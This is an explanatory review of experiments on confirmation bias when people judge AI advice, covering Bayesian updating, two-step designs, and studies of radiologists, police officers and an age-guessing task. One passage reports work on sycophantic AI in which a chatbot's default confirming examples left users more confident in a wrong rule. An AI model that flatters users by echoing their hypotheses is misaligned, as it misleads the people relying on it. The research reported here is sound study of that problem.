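# Confirmation bias when people evaluate AI outputs: how experiments measure it and what they find

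## What confirmation bias is and how AI-advice experiments test for it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour or accept information that fits what one already believes, beyond what the evidence warrants. Psychologists have run experiments on it for more than sixty years, mostly with puzzles, written arguments and reports of research. In newer experiments, researchers test whether people who already have an answer accept an AI system's answer more readily, and check it less, when it matches their own.

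*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a long review of the older literature, describes the bias as selecting and weighing evidence one-sidedly without meaning to, and often without noticing. An attorney, by contrast, gathers favourable evidence on purpose. People show the bias when evaluating beliefs they would like to keep, but also when evaluating hypotheses in which they have no stake. The second case is harder to understand, and it matters here because people consult AI systems on many questions they do not much care about.

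Confirmation bias can affect how people search for evidence, interpret it and remember it. Suppose a parent thinks a child's rash is an allergy. The parent's search is biased if they ask a chatbot only which foods cause rashes like it, because the answer will probably leave out infection. Their interpretation is biased if the chatbot mentions infection anyway and they dismiss those lines as boilerplate while taking the lines about allergy as the answer. Memory is biased when people later recall the evidence as fitting their view better than it did. Nickerson cites work in which children and young adults did this, sometimes by misremembering the evidence and sometimes by misremembering their own theory. AI-advice experiments typically collect the final answer soon after the output appears, so they provide little evidence about memory.

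### Two older experiments

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the triple followed a simple rule. The students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and learned each time whether the triple fitted the rule. Wason asked them to announce a rule only once they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". A student who suspected "going up by twos" and tried 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, would hear yes both times and learn nothing about whether the numbers had to go up by twos.

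Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of triples that conflicted with the student's stated reasons by the number that fitted them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. The six also tried an average of eight triples before announcing a rule, while the 22 tried fewer than four. After students were told their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule in more than half the cases. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gives the same puzzle to language models, counts 21 of the 29 students as eventually finding the right rule.

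The psychologist Wetherick objected in 1962 that you can't tell from a test what the tester intended. A student who writes 3-5-7 may be trying to confirm "going up by twos" or to rule out "even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants clearly understood the idea of trying to disprove a guess, but many did not.

Testing cases that fit one's hypothesis can be sensible. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, review work showing that it comes close to the best strategy when the target is rare. It fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the true rule, as "up by twos" is narrower than "increasing". They then ran a version of the puzzle with 557 participants in which the rule was "all three numbers must be even" and a chatbot supplied the triples. When the triples came from a random list of even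 numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9 per cent did, and participants became slightly more confident. The participants never picked a triple themselves, and Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a rational reasoner who mistook such selected examples for a fair sample would also grow more confident in a wrong answer. So a user who becomes more confident in a mistake while talking to an AI may be biased, or may be reasoning well from an unrepresentative sample.

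The other classic experiment tested how people interpret evidence, rather than how they search for it, as Wason's did. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates, half of them supporters of capital punishment and half opponents. They showed each student two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. The students read each study's result first, then its method and criticisms of it, and rated how convincing the study was on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.4 and the anti-deterrence study −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. By the end, both groups reported that their original views had become stronger.

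The ratings result holds up much better than the polarization result. Guess and Coppock (2020) reran the procedure on 118 people and obtained nearly the same pattern, but they argue that the original lacked a control condition. Because everyone saw both studies, the effect of each study could not be isolated. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) describes polarization as real but infrequent. There is a hint of this even in the 1979 figures. After reading only the result of the anti-deterrence study, supporters reported a shift of 0.7 points against capital punishment, but after reading the details and criticisms, they reported a shift of 0.7 points in its favour.

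This dispute also affects AI studies. A person can rate a piece of evidence as poor and still shift their view towards it, so a low rating for an AI output that contradicts the user's view does not establish that the user ignored it.

### Automation bias, anchoring and plain stubbornness

Suppose a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and thinks the patient has pneumonia. An AI system then reports either pneumonia or heart failure.

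If the doctor has a confirmation bias, an AI diagnosis of pneumonia, which matches her own, will make her more confident than it should, and she may stop investigating. If the AI's diagnosis is heart failure, she will look for a flaw in it and lower her confidence less than she should.

Automation bias is excessive deference to a machine's output, whether or not that output fits the user's own view. A doctor with this bias who has diagnosed pneumonia switches to heart failure because an AI suggests it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a study of pathologists, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people overlook what the AI failed to detect, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. A doctor with confirmation bias would instead keep pneumonia when the AI contradicts it, but if the AI agrees, both doctors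 keep pneumonia and their biases can't be told apart. If pneumonia is wrong, both end up with a false confirmation, a wrong initial judgment reinforced by an AI output that is wrong in the same way.

Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees or gives on their later judgments, so its direction depends on which answer comes first. If a doctor sees the AI's output before she has formed a view, anchoring pulls her towards that output, and the result resembles automation bias. If she has already written down "pneumonia", anchoring pulls her towards her own answer, and the result resembles confirmation bias.

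Finally, some doctors give little weight to anyone's opinion but their own. Such a doctor also sticks with pneumonia when the AI reports heart failure, but she differs in that the AI's agreement leaves her about as sure as she was before. Numerical answers are harder to interpret because people often discount advice more heavily the farther it is from their own estimate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes this in reviewing earlier work, but also cites clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong initial disagreement.

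*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes anchoring and confirmation bias with a single model. In the model, a decision-maker combines a prior belief, the facts of the case and the AI output using Bayes' theorem, but may give any of the three too much or too little weight. Anchoring on the AI means giving its output too much weight, and confirmation bias means giving the prior belief too much weight. Because the model treats confirmation bias as a fixed weight on the prior belief, the AI output counts for the same amount whether or not it agrees with that belief. This describes a doctor who is slow to change their mind, but to describe one who accepts agreeing advice and dismisses contradicting advice, the weight on the AI output would have to depend on whether it agrees with the doctor's prior belief.

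### One answer or two

To tell whether an AI output agrees with a participant, experimenters need to know what the participant thought before seeing it. In the two-step design, participants therefore answer alone first, then see the AI output and answer again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this as a classic format, called the judge-advisor system, that researchers on human-AI decisions have widely adopted.

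In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), for example, 81 participants read a short description of a patient's symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice, which the participants took for an AI symptom checker, then recommended a diagnosis, and they picked and rated again. The researchers had written a recommendation for each diagnosis in advance, and no AI model was running. The software played a recommendation that agreed with the participant's first choice on four of the eight trials and one that disagreed on the other four, with cases assigned at random.

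The coin flip made agreement random, so a difference between the two kinds of trial must come from the agreement itself. A real AI system will tend to agree with people on easy cases, where they already have good reason to feel sure. However, the researchers scored no diagnosis as correct, so their results cannot show who should have switched.

Other researchers add stages. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. This order lets the researchers separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation.

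In the one-step design, participants see the case and the AI output together and answer once, as they would with many real tools. Researchers don't record what participants thought before seeing the output, so they must infer it, for instance from attitudes they surveyed earlier or from the answers that similar people gave without AI.

A drawback of the two-step design is that writing down an answer may change how a person treats whatever comes next. Nickerson reads the evidence as showing that once people have taken a position, they mainly try to defend it, even if they were even-handed until then.

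Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start (the one-step group), and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first (the two-step group). When the AI flagged a finding, the one-step group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the two-step group 65 per cent. The two-step group revised only about 5 per cent of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed.

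Commitment would explain this, but so would other things. The AI's flags may have anchored the one-step group, in which case the 71 per cent is the distorted figure. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, and experienced radiologists may just trust their own reading. The two-step group agreed less with the AI whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion, which looks more like commitment than careful independent thought. But 19 participants and a gap of six percentage points are too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

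Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the pathologists' unaided estimates and their AI-assisted ones, which should weaken the influence of the first answer. The gap also creates a problem, because a pathologist may estimate the same image differently the second time even without AI. With the usual gap of a few seconds, a two-step study may produce some of the stubbornness it is meant to measure, and its results may not apply to people who never write down a first answer.

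### What researchers record

| What researchers record | What they take it to show |
|---|---|
| Whether the final choice differs from the first (over many trials, the switching rate) | Readiness to give up a view when the AI contradicts it |
| Whether participants accept the recommendation | Whether advice gains acceptance by fitting their view |
| Change in stated confidence | The force of agreement or contradiction, even where the choice stays the same |
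| How far a numerical estimate moves towards the advice (the weight of advice) | The influence of the advice, by degrees |
| Time spent deciding or looking | How closely people examine welcome and unwelcome output |
| Questions asked and material opened | Biased search, including selective exposure: choosing material that supports one's view |
| Ratings of quality or trust | Biased interpretation |

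None of these measures is enough alone. Switching is the most obvious measure but also the easiest to misread. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found many switches when the AI contradicted people and almost none when it agreed with them, but they concede that automation bias alone would produce the same pattern. They base their case for confirmation bias on confidence and response time instead.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer scrutinising arguments against their beliefs and then judge them weaker, which is a precedent for using response time to measure confirmation bias. But people would take longer over a contradiction even without bias, because they have more to work out. Increased confidence is also an ambiguous measure, because a second opinion that matches one's own is often real evidence and should raise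 confidence somewhat. Whether the increase is too large depends on how much agreement from that source should count.

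## How much agreement should change a rational person's mind

Suppose a woman gets an odd email and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is a scam. An AI system that correctly labels 80 per cent of scams and 80 per cent of legitimate emails of this kind also labels it a scam. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much her confidence should rise.

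Her 70 per cent confidence that the email is a scam equals odds of 7 to 3. The AI labels 80 per cent of scams as scams, but only 20 per cent of genuine emails as scams, so its agreement should multiply her odds by four, to 28 to 3, or about 90 per cent. If the AI had labelled the email genuine, she should have divided her odds by four, to 7 to 12, or about 37 per cent. She would then change her answer to genuine and be about 63 per cent sure of it.

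These steps are the same size in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, although one is up 20 percentage points and the other down 33. On this scale she starts at 0.85, and the AI's label adds or subtracts 1.39. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, so the scale is convenient for testing whether people treat agreeing and contradicting advice alike.

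The two changes in her confidence differ in percentage points because she already expected the AI to agree. Given her beliefs, it has a 62 per cent chance of agreeing, which would raise her confidence by 20 points, and a 38 per cent chance of disagreeing, which would lower it by 33. These changes average out to about zero, as they must, because if she expected the advice to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. So a rational person who gains confidence when an AI agrees must lose some when it disagrees, however good they think the AI is.

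This assumes that the AI's mistakes are independent of hers. If she and the AI tend to misjudge the same emails, the AI might still be right 80 per cent of the time overall, but 90 per cent of the time when she is right and only 57 per cent when she is wrong. Agreement should then raise her confidence less, to 83 per cent instead of 90, and contradiction should lower it more, to 29 per cent instead of 37.

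### Three options

When there are more than two possible answers, average confidence is a poor measure of bias. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having flu, 25 per cent of having Covid and 25 per cent of having a cold. An AI names the right illness 70 per cent of the time and each wrong one 15 per cent of the time.

If the AI names flu, the doctor multiplies her initial probability for each illness by the chance that the AI would name flu if the patient had that illness. That gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for flu and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 for each of the others. Dividing 0.35 by the total gives flu a probability of 82 per cent. If the AI names Covid, the same calculation gives Covid 61 per cent, flu 26 and a cold 13. The doctor switches to Covid and is more confident in it than the 50 per cent she initially gave flu.

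An experimenter who records only confidence in the final answer will see it rise by 32 points after agreement and by 11 after contradiction. If half the trials are of each kind, average confidence rises from 50 to about 72 per cent, mostly because of the agreeing trials, even though the doctor has made no error. The same problem applies to the AI symptom-checker experiment, where participants also chose among three diagnoses.

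It helps to track confidence in the initial answer instead, which rises from 50 to 82 per cent if the AI agrees and falls to 26 per cent if it disagrees. The steps are still unequal in log-odds, at 1.54 up and 1.04 down, because an AI answer of Covid lowers the odds of flu against Covid but leaves the odds of flu against a cold unchanged. The odds of flu against Covid change by the same factor in both cases, up when the AI names flu and down when it names Covid.

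### Why trust can follow agreement

People often can't check whether an AI was right. When they can't, its agreement with them is one of the few signs of its quality. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why agreement is useful evidence. If a person is right with probability a, and an adviser is independently right with probability b, they agree on a two-option question with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). As long as the person does better than chance, better advisers agree with them more often.

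Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure of her own answer and thinks an AI is equally likely to be 90 per cent accurate or no better than a coin toss. The accurate AI would agree with her 74 per cent of the time, and the coin-toss AI would agree 50 per cent of the time. If the AI agrees, she should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that it is the accurate one from 50 to about 60 per cent. If it disagrees, she should lower her estimate to about 34 per cent. She can learn more when she is surer of her own answer. If she were 95 per cent sure, her estimate should rise to about 63 per cent after agreement or fall to about 22 per cent after disagreement. If she were only guessing, she would learn nothing about the AI from its agreement.

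So a user who rates an AI more highly after it agrees with her may be reasoning correctly. This does not justify responding more strongly to its current answer when that answer agrees with her. While she is undecided, the AI's expected accuracy is 70 per cent, and an adviser of that accuracy should move her equally far in log-odds whichever answer it gives. Its agreement or disagreement should instead affect how much weight she gives its next answer. She should expect that answer to be right 74 per cent of the time if the AI has just agreed with her and 64 per cent if it has not, whether or not she likes the next answer.

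Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn about advisers in this way. Their 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which had more. The task was tuned so that they would be right about 71 per cent of the time. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, presented as people rather than as AI systems, and answered again. Two of the advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. By the formula, a typical volunteer would agree with the better advisers on 62 per cent of trials and with the worse ones on 54 per cent, only a small difference. Half the volunteers never learned which of their answers were wrong, yet the better advisers still swayed them more. These volunteers also tended to rate the better advisers as more trustworthy, but in that group alone the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

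Judging an adviser's reliability by how often it agrees with you fails when the adviser shares your errors, because each shared mistake makes it seem more reliable. In the extreme case, an AI agrees only because the user has already stated a view, and its agreement is no evidence that the view is correct or that the AI is reliable.

It can even be rational to choose a source biased towards one's own view. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) had participants guess whether a hidden state was green or orange after consulting one of two biased computerized sources. Some sources could give false signals. Suppose a participant thinks green is 70 per cent likely. One source always signals green when the state is green, but also does so in 40 per cent of orange cases. The other is equally biased towards orange. The participant will guess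 right 88 per cent of the time with the green-leaning source, because its orange signals are never false, and 72 per cent of the time with the other.

In other problems, the sources never gave a false signal but sometimes gave no information, so the better choice was the source that leaned against the participant's belief. A participant leaning towards green will guess green anyway if no information comes, so a source that reliably reveals orange is more useful. Charness and colleagues found that people who always chose the source leaning towards their own belief were as common as people who chose correctly in both kinds of problem. The participants had no attachment to either colour and knew exactly how each source worked, so neither wishful thinking nor distrust of the other side can explain the error. Charness and colleagues attribute it to faulty reasoning about what makes a biased source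 informative.

### A regression that isolates the bias

If researchers record beliefs as probabilities before and after the advice, they can estimate how much each kind of advice counts:

final log-odds = d × initial log-odds + g × (1 if the AI agreed) − h × (1 if the AI contradicted)

Both log-odds refer to the participant's initial answer. For the woman with the email, d should be 1, and g and h should both be 1.39. If g and h are equal, she undervalues the AI generally when they are too small and defers to it too much when they are too large. One kind of confirmation bias, accepting advice that agrees with her and dismissing advice that doesn't, makes g larger than h. Rastogi and colleagues modelled confirmation bias as a d above 1, which means she clings to her first view whatever the AI answers.

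Suppose she gives agreement its full weight but contradiction only half. Agreement still raises her confidence to 90 per cent. Contradiction lowers her odds from 7:3 to 7:6, or 54 per cent, so she keeps an answer she ought to drop.

But comparing g and h can mislead researchers about bias, whether or not the two differ. When the woman and the AI make the same mistakes, as in the overlapping version of the example, the correct values are 0.73 for agreement and 1.73 for contradiction. A researcher who found equal coefficients there and reported no bias would be wrong, because the woman would be giving agreement too much weight. With three options, however, a doctor who updates correctly has a larger coefficient for agreement than for contradiction.

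Pooling participants can also bias the estimates. People whose AI has often agreed with them have reason to trust it more, and they also supply more of the agreeing trials. The pooled estimate of g can then exceed h even if each person treats both kinds of advice alike, so it is safer to compare trials within a person. People who start at the top of the scale can't move any higher when the AI agrees with them, which makes the estimate of g too low.

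### Radiologists who undervalued AI predictions

Economists had already used a version of this equation, with a single coefficient for advice, to study radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight and treat them as independent of their own observations.

In a paper revised in August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues describe 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of the probability of each abnormality. The researchers scored the radiologists and the AI against the average opinion of five specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's estimates led radiologists to close about 18 per cent of the usual gap between their own estimates and the AI's, but on average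 they became no more accurate.

The researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where a perfect Bayesian would give both a weight of 1. With those weights, the woman with the email would go from 70 to 75 per cent after agreement, instead of to 90. After contradiction she would fall to about 60 instead of 37, so she would keep her answer when she should switch. She would be discounting agreement as heavily as contradiction, but an experimenter who looked only at the contradicting trials might mistake this for confirmation bias.

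Ignoring the overlap also led radiologists to adjust some estimates in the wrong direction. When the AI put the chance of an abnormality between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas someone who allowed for the AI and the radiologist having looked at the same X-ray would have lowered them. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

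As with the pathologists, some of the change between the radiologists' readings may have had nothing to do with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues partly addressed this by using other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for noise in each radiologist's unaided judgment. Their equation has no separate terms for agreement and contradiction, so it can't show whether the radiologists undervalued one more than the other.

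### Guessing ages with an AI's help

A much larger set of before-and-after beliefs shows how the response depends on what people thought first. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) recruited 377 US residents and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here how the AI arrives at its recommendations.) For each face, participants used a slider to estimate the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken. They then saw a message from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. Either the first or the final answer could decide whether they won a $6 bonus, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty. The researchers dropped the few rounds that ran out of time, which left 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

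The experimenters told 189 participants nothing about how the AI worked or how accurate it was. They told the other 188 that it was right about 76 per cent of the time, better than most humans, and that it correctly identified about 83 per cent of people over 21 and 70 per cent of people under 21. The extra information made almost no difference to how people revised their beliefs. Afterwards the two groups gave nearly the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, 67 and 68 per cent.

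Participants kept their initial answer in 78.6 per cent of rounds. Their accuracy rose only from 61.8 per cent for initial answers to 66.2 per cent for final ones, and most of them would have done better by copying the AI.

How far participants moved when the AI contradicted them depended heavily on where they had started. The last column of the table below applies Bayes' theorem to the AI's actual hit rates, assuming its errors were unrelated to the participants'. The middle two rows use the midpoint of a ten-point band as the starting point.

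| Initial belief that the person was over 21 | AI recommendation | Average final belief | Final belief by Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |

When contradicted, people who were nearly certain lowered their confidence far more than the benchmark requires, and people who were unsure lowered theirs far less. A simple confirmation-bias account predicts that the people with the firmest views would resist contradiction most. It doesn't predict such a large change among people who were nearly certain, or that they would move more, relative to the benchmark, than people who were unsure.

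Agreement had very little effect. When participants had put the chance at 90 per cent or more and the AI recommended "Over 21", their answers changed by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Lack of room to rise explains much of this, since a Bayesian who started at 97.6 per cent would have gained only about 1.5 points. But it can't explain why average movement after the same recommendation was already close to zero for people who started above about 62 per cent. By the Bayesian benchmark, someone who started at 65 per cent should have risen to about 84. If people readily accept advice that suits them, their answers should have risen noticeably in this range.

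Overconfidence may explain the large drops in confidence after disagreeing advice. About 14 per cent of all initial beliefs were between 96 and 100 per cent, but participants were right only 62 per cent of the time. If those beliefs were overconfident, it was reasonable to lower them sharply. Careless use of the slider is a weaker explanation, because it would probably have changed beliefs after agreeing advice as well. People may also be less willing to change a diagnosis or a political belief than a quick guess about a stranger's age, which took a median of four seconds for the first answer.

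Kovach and colleagues fitted three models to the data. One, which they call quasi-Bayesian, is essentially the equation used for the radiologists, with an added lean towards one of the answers. The fitted weights, 0.51 on the AI's evidence and 0.78 on the initial belief, again indicate that people underweight the AI. But any model of this type predicts small changes in belief when people start out nearly certain, and the participants made large ones. With the fitted values, a participant who starts at 2.5 per cent and sees "Over 21" should end at about 10 per cent, but the actual average was 32 per cent.

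In another model, the contraction rule, people move a fixed fraction of the way from their initial belief towards a target, the typical belief for that recommendation. The fitted target for "Over 21" was 85 per cent, and people moved 30 per cent of the way to it, which puts the same participant at about 27 per cent. The rule's weakness is that it also makes very confident people less confident when the AI agrees with them, since someone at 97 per cent would move down towards 85.

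The last model, weighted inertial updating, uses the literal meaning of "more likely". If participants already think the person is probably over 21, they learn nothing new from "More likely Over 21" and keep their estimate. Otherwise, they move part of the way to 50 per cent, the closest estimate that would make the statement true. In the fitted model they move 56 per cent of the way, so the participant who started at 2.5 per cent would end at about 29 per cent.

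The quasi-Bayesian model captured 42 per cent of the predictable variation in people's final beliefs, while inertial updating and the contraction rule each captured about 91 per cent. Inertial updating has only one adjustable number, compared with three for the quasi-Bayesian model and four for the contraction rule. A looser version of inertial updating, in which the threshold could differ from 50 per cent, captured 95 per cent. However, the quasi-Bayesian model fit 38 per cent of participants better than this looser version did, and 32 people never changed an answer.

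The success of the inertial model suggests that agreement had so little effect partly because of how the AI's recommendation was worded. A participant who already thought there was a 65 per cent chance that someone was over 21 could fully accept "More likely Over 21" and see no reason to change that estimate. An AI that gave a probability or an argument might well make people surer. Kovach and colleagues re-examined the data from the radiologists, who saw probabilities. They found signs that contradiction changed the radiologists' views most when those views were extreme, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

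### When people don't know how accurate the AI is

The Bayesian figures in the table are one benchmark among many. A participant who knew nothing about the AI had to guess its accuracy, and different guesses justify very different revisions. Someone who is 70 per cent confident before the AI agrees should rise to 75 per cent if they assume the AI is right 56 per cent of the time, but to 95 per cent if they assume it is right 89 per cent of the time.

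The participants who did learn the AI's accuracy were not much better able to work out how far to change their minds. They knew how often it was right about faces in general, but they needed to know how often it was right about faces like the one in front of them. If a face was hard for a participant to judge, the AI might well have done badly on it too. The AI and the participants agreed in 62.5 per cent of rounds, compared with the roughly 56 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated, so participants needed to allow for some overlap in errors. Kovach and colleagues show that if this kind of dependence can take any form, Bayes' theorem can justify any single change in belief, provided that neither the old belief nor the new one is completely certain.

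Under Bayes' theorem, a person who gives a claim a probability of zero or one can never revise it, whatever the evidence. Participants often did move away from the ends of the scale, which Kovach and colleagues count against Bayesian accounts. This evidence may be weaker than it seems, because someone who drags a slider to zero may just mean "very unlikely", but the quasi-Bayesian model still fitted worse when the researchers allowed for that.

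The balance between gains and losses also still applies, because it holds whatever accuracy a person assumes the AI has. People who start from the same belief and expect the AI to disagree some of the time can't rationally lose confidence after contradiction without gaining any after agreement. Participants who began at around 65 per cent lost confidence after contradiction but gained roughly none after agreement. Confirmation bias would have produced the opposite imbalance, with gains after agreement too large relative to the losses after contradiction.

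## Scripted recommendations: acceptance, trust and confidence

Some researchers isolate the effect of agreement by writing the AI's output themselves and randomly assigning whether it matches the participant's view, as in the symptom-checker experiment. Participants usually read short written cases, called vignettes. The researchers record whether participants accept the recommendation, how much they trust it or how confident they feel afterwards, but don't score their answers as right or wrong.

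### Police officers and psychologists

Two earlier studies tested professionals. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers completed 294 vignettes in total. Each vignette was a dispatch report about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. The officer had to choose which of two locations to go to to help fence off the area, and a mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

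The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location would fit their professional intuition. Officers told them, for instance, that cash-machine robbers almost always escape by highway in fast cars, so of the two locations, only the one near the highway entrance fit. The researchers then randomly assigned which of the two the AI recommended.

Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.25 for recommendations that fitted professional intuition and 4.87 for those that didn't. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but officers trusted the AI moderately in both cases, so Selten and colleagues go too far when they write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought".

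Some recommendations came with a one-sentence explanation. For the location away from the highway, the explanation was that robbers could not then flee into the neighbouring town. Explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. When recommendations went against intuition, average trust was 4.98 with an explanation and 4.73 without. When they matched intuition, it was about 5.25 either way. An experiment of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

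There is less evidence about officers' behaviour than about their feelings. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that fits their judgment, but they report only how following varied with trust, not how often officers followed each kind of recommendation. In one version of their analysis, an officer with a trust score of 4.87 would follow the AI about 57 per cent of the time, and one with a score of 5.25 about 59 per cent, a difference of only about two percentage points.

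Officers may well have chosen the fitting location much more often than that, but they may also have preferred it without any advice. Another group of officers chose without a recommendation, which could have settled this, but the researchers left that group out because it did not bear on their preregistered hypotheses.

Another weakness is that the researchers did not ask officers which location they favoured before the AI recommended one. They asked afterwards how well the recommendation matched the officer's own judgment. The size of the difference in those answers suggests that a randomly chosen officer given supposedly fitting advice would report a better match than one given contradicting advice only about two times in three. Some of the advice labelled as contradicting therefore probably agreed with the officer's view, which would make a real effect look smaller.

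The effect might also be exaggerated. Among officers who saw no explanation, those with fitting advice reported more trust in technology generally than the others did, at 5.60 against 5.03. The gap in trust in the recommendation was also largest among officers who saw no explanation, at about half a point, compared with about a quarter of a point among those who saw explanations. The researchers suggest that the advice itself may have raised or lowered general trust in technology, but chance may also have put more technology enthusiasts in one group.

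In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) recruited mental-health professionals, along with psychology students who had a good knowledge of assessment and triage (deciding what care a patient needs, and how urgently). Participants made a preliminary diagnosis of a written case and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. The researchers compared different people who received different kinds of advice (a between-subjects design). Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

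Acceptance is hard to interpret, however. A psychologist who ignored the AI would still appear to accept every recommendation that matched her diagnosis and reject every one that did not. Ignoring the AI can therefore produce a large gap in acceptance, much as obeying it can produce a large gap in switching.

Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of the AI when its recommendation differed from their judgment. This could be overconfidence, or it could be reasonable, since people who are more likely to be right have more reason to think the AI is wrong when they disagree with it. The participants reported their own expertise, so it is hard to know how many had enough to justify their scepticism.

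### The symptom checker

The symptom-checker experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues improves on both these designs. Each of its 81 participants gave a diagnosis first, then received both agreeing and contradicting advice. Someone who distrusts or obeys all AI systems therefore contributes equally to both sides of the comparison. The researchers also recorded confidence before and after the advice, a measure neither earlier study relied on.

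Each recommendation was two or three spoken sentences that named a diagnosis and explained how it fit the symptoms, for example by pointing out that they began right after a large meal. The results cover 648 trials, half of each kind.

| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Confidence before the advice (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Confidence after the advice | 5.42 | 4.34 |
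| Change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final diagnosis | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

When the AI had just supported their diagnosis, participants abandoned it in only four of 324 trials. Most participants (79 per cent) changed their minds at least once after the AI contradicted them. This suggests that they did not simply dismiss unwelcome advice, but it is weak evidence about whether they gave that advice less weight than it deserved.

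Participants' confidence rose by nearly a full point after advice that agreed with them and fell by almost nothing after advice that contradicted them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, arguing that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gain after agreement.

The −0.09 average mixes two groups of answers. On 176 of the contradicted trials, participants kept their diagnosis, and their confidence in it fell by an average of 0.36 points. On the other 148, they switched, and they were on average 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Someone who switches from "probably a stomach ulcer, 4 out of 7" to "probably gallstones, 4 out of 7" has a confidence change of zero, even if her confidence in the ulcer has collapsed. As with the doctor choosing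 between flu, Covid and a cold, a rational person can lose confidence in one answer and end up more confident in another.

The researchers knew this and repeated the analysis using only trials on which participants kept their first answer. Agreement still raised confidence by about one point more than contradiction did. This comparison follows confidence in the same diagnosis throughout, but it leaves out the trials on which contradiction had the most effect. The AI had failed to persuade the people who kept their diagnosis, so it isn't surprising that their confidence fell only a little.

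Whether the asymmetry is real depends on how much confidence participants who switched lost in the diagnosis they gave up, and the researchers didn't ask them. If that loss averaged about 1.7 points on the seven-point scale, participants would have lost an average of about 0.96 points of confidence in their first answer across all contradicted trials. That equals the gain after agreement, so there would be no asymmetry. A drop of 1.7 points seems quite believable for someone who has just decided that a different diagnosis is more likely. If the loss was half a point, the researchers are right about the asymmetry, but I see no way to tell from the answers they collected.

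The argument from deference has a similar gap. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues write that a person who merely deferred to the AI would change confidence by a comparable amount in both directions. But someone who defers after a contradiction adopts the AI's diagnosis and then rates their confidence in that diagnosis, so the rating need not fall. Pure deference doesn't explain why people ended up surer after agreement than after contradiction. Ordinary weighing of evidence does, because anyone who gives some weight to both opinions will be surest when the two agree.

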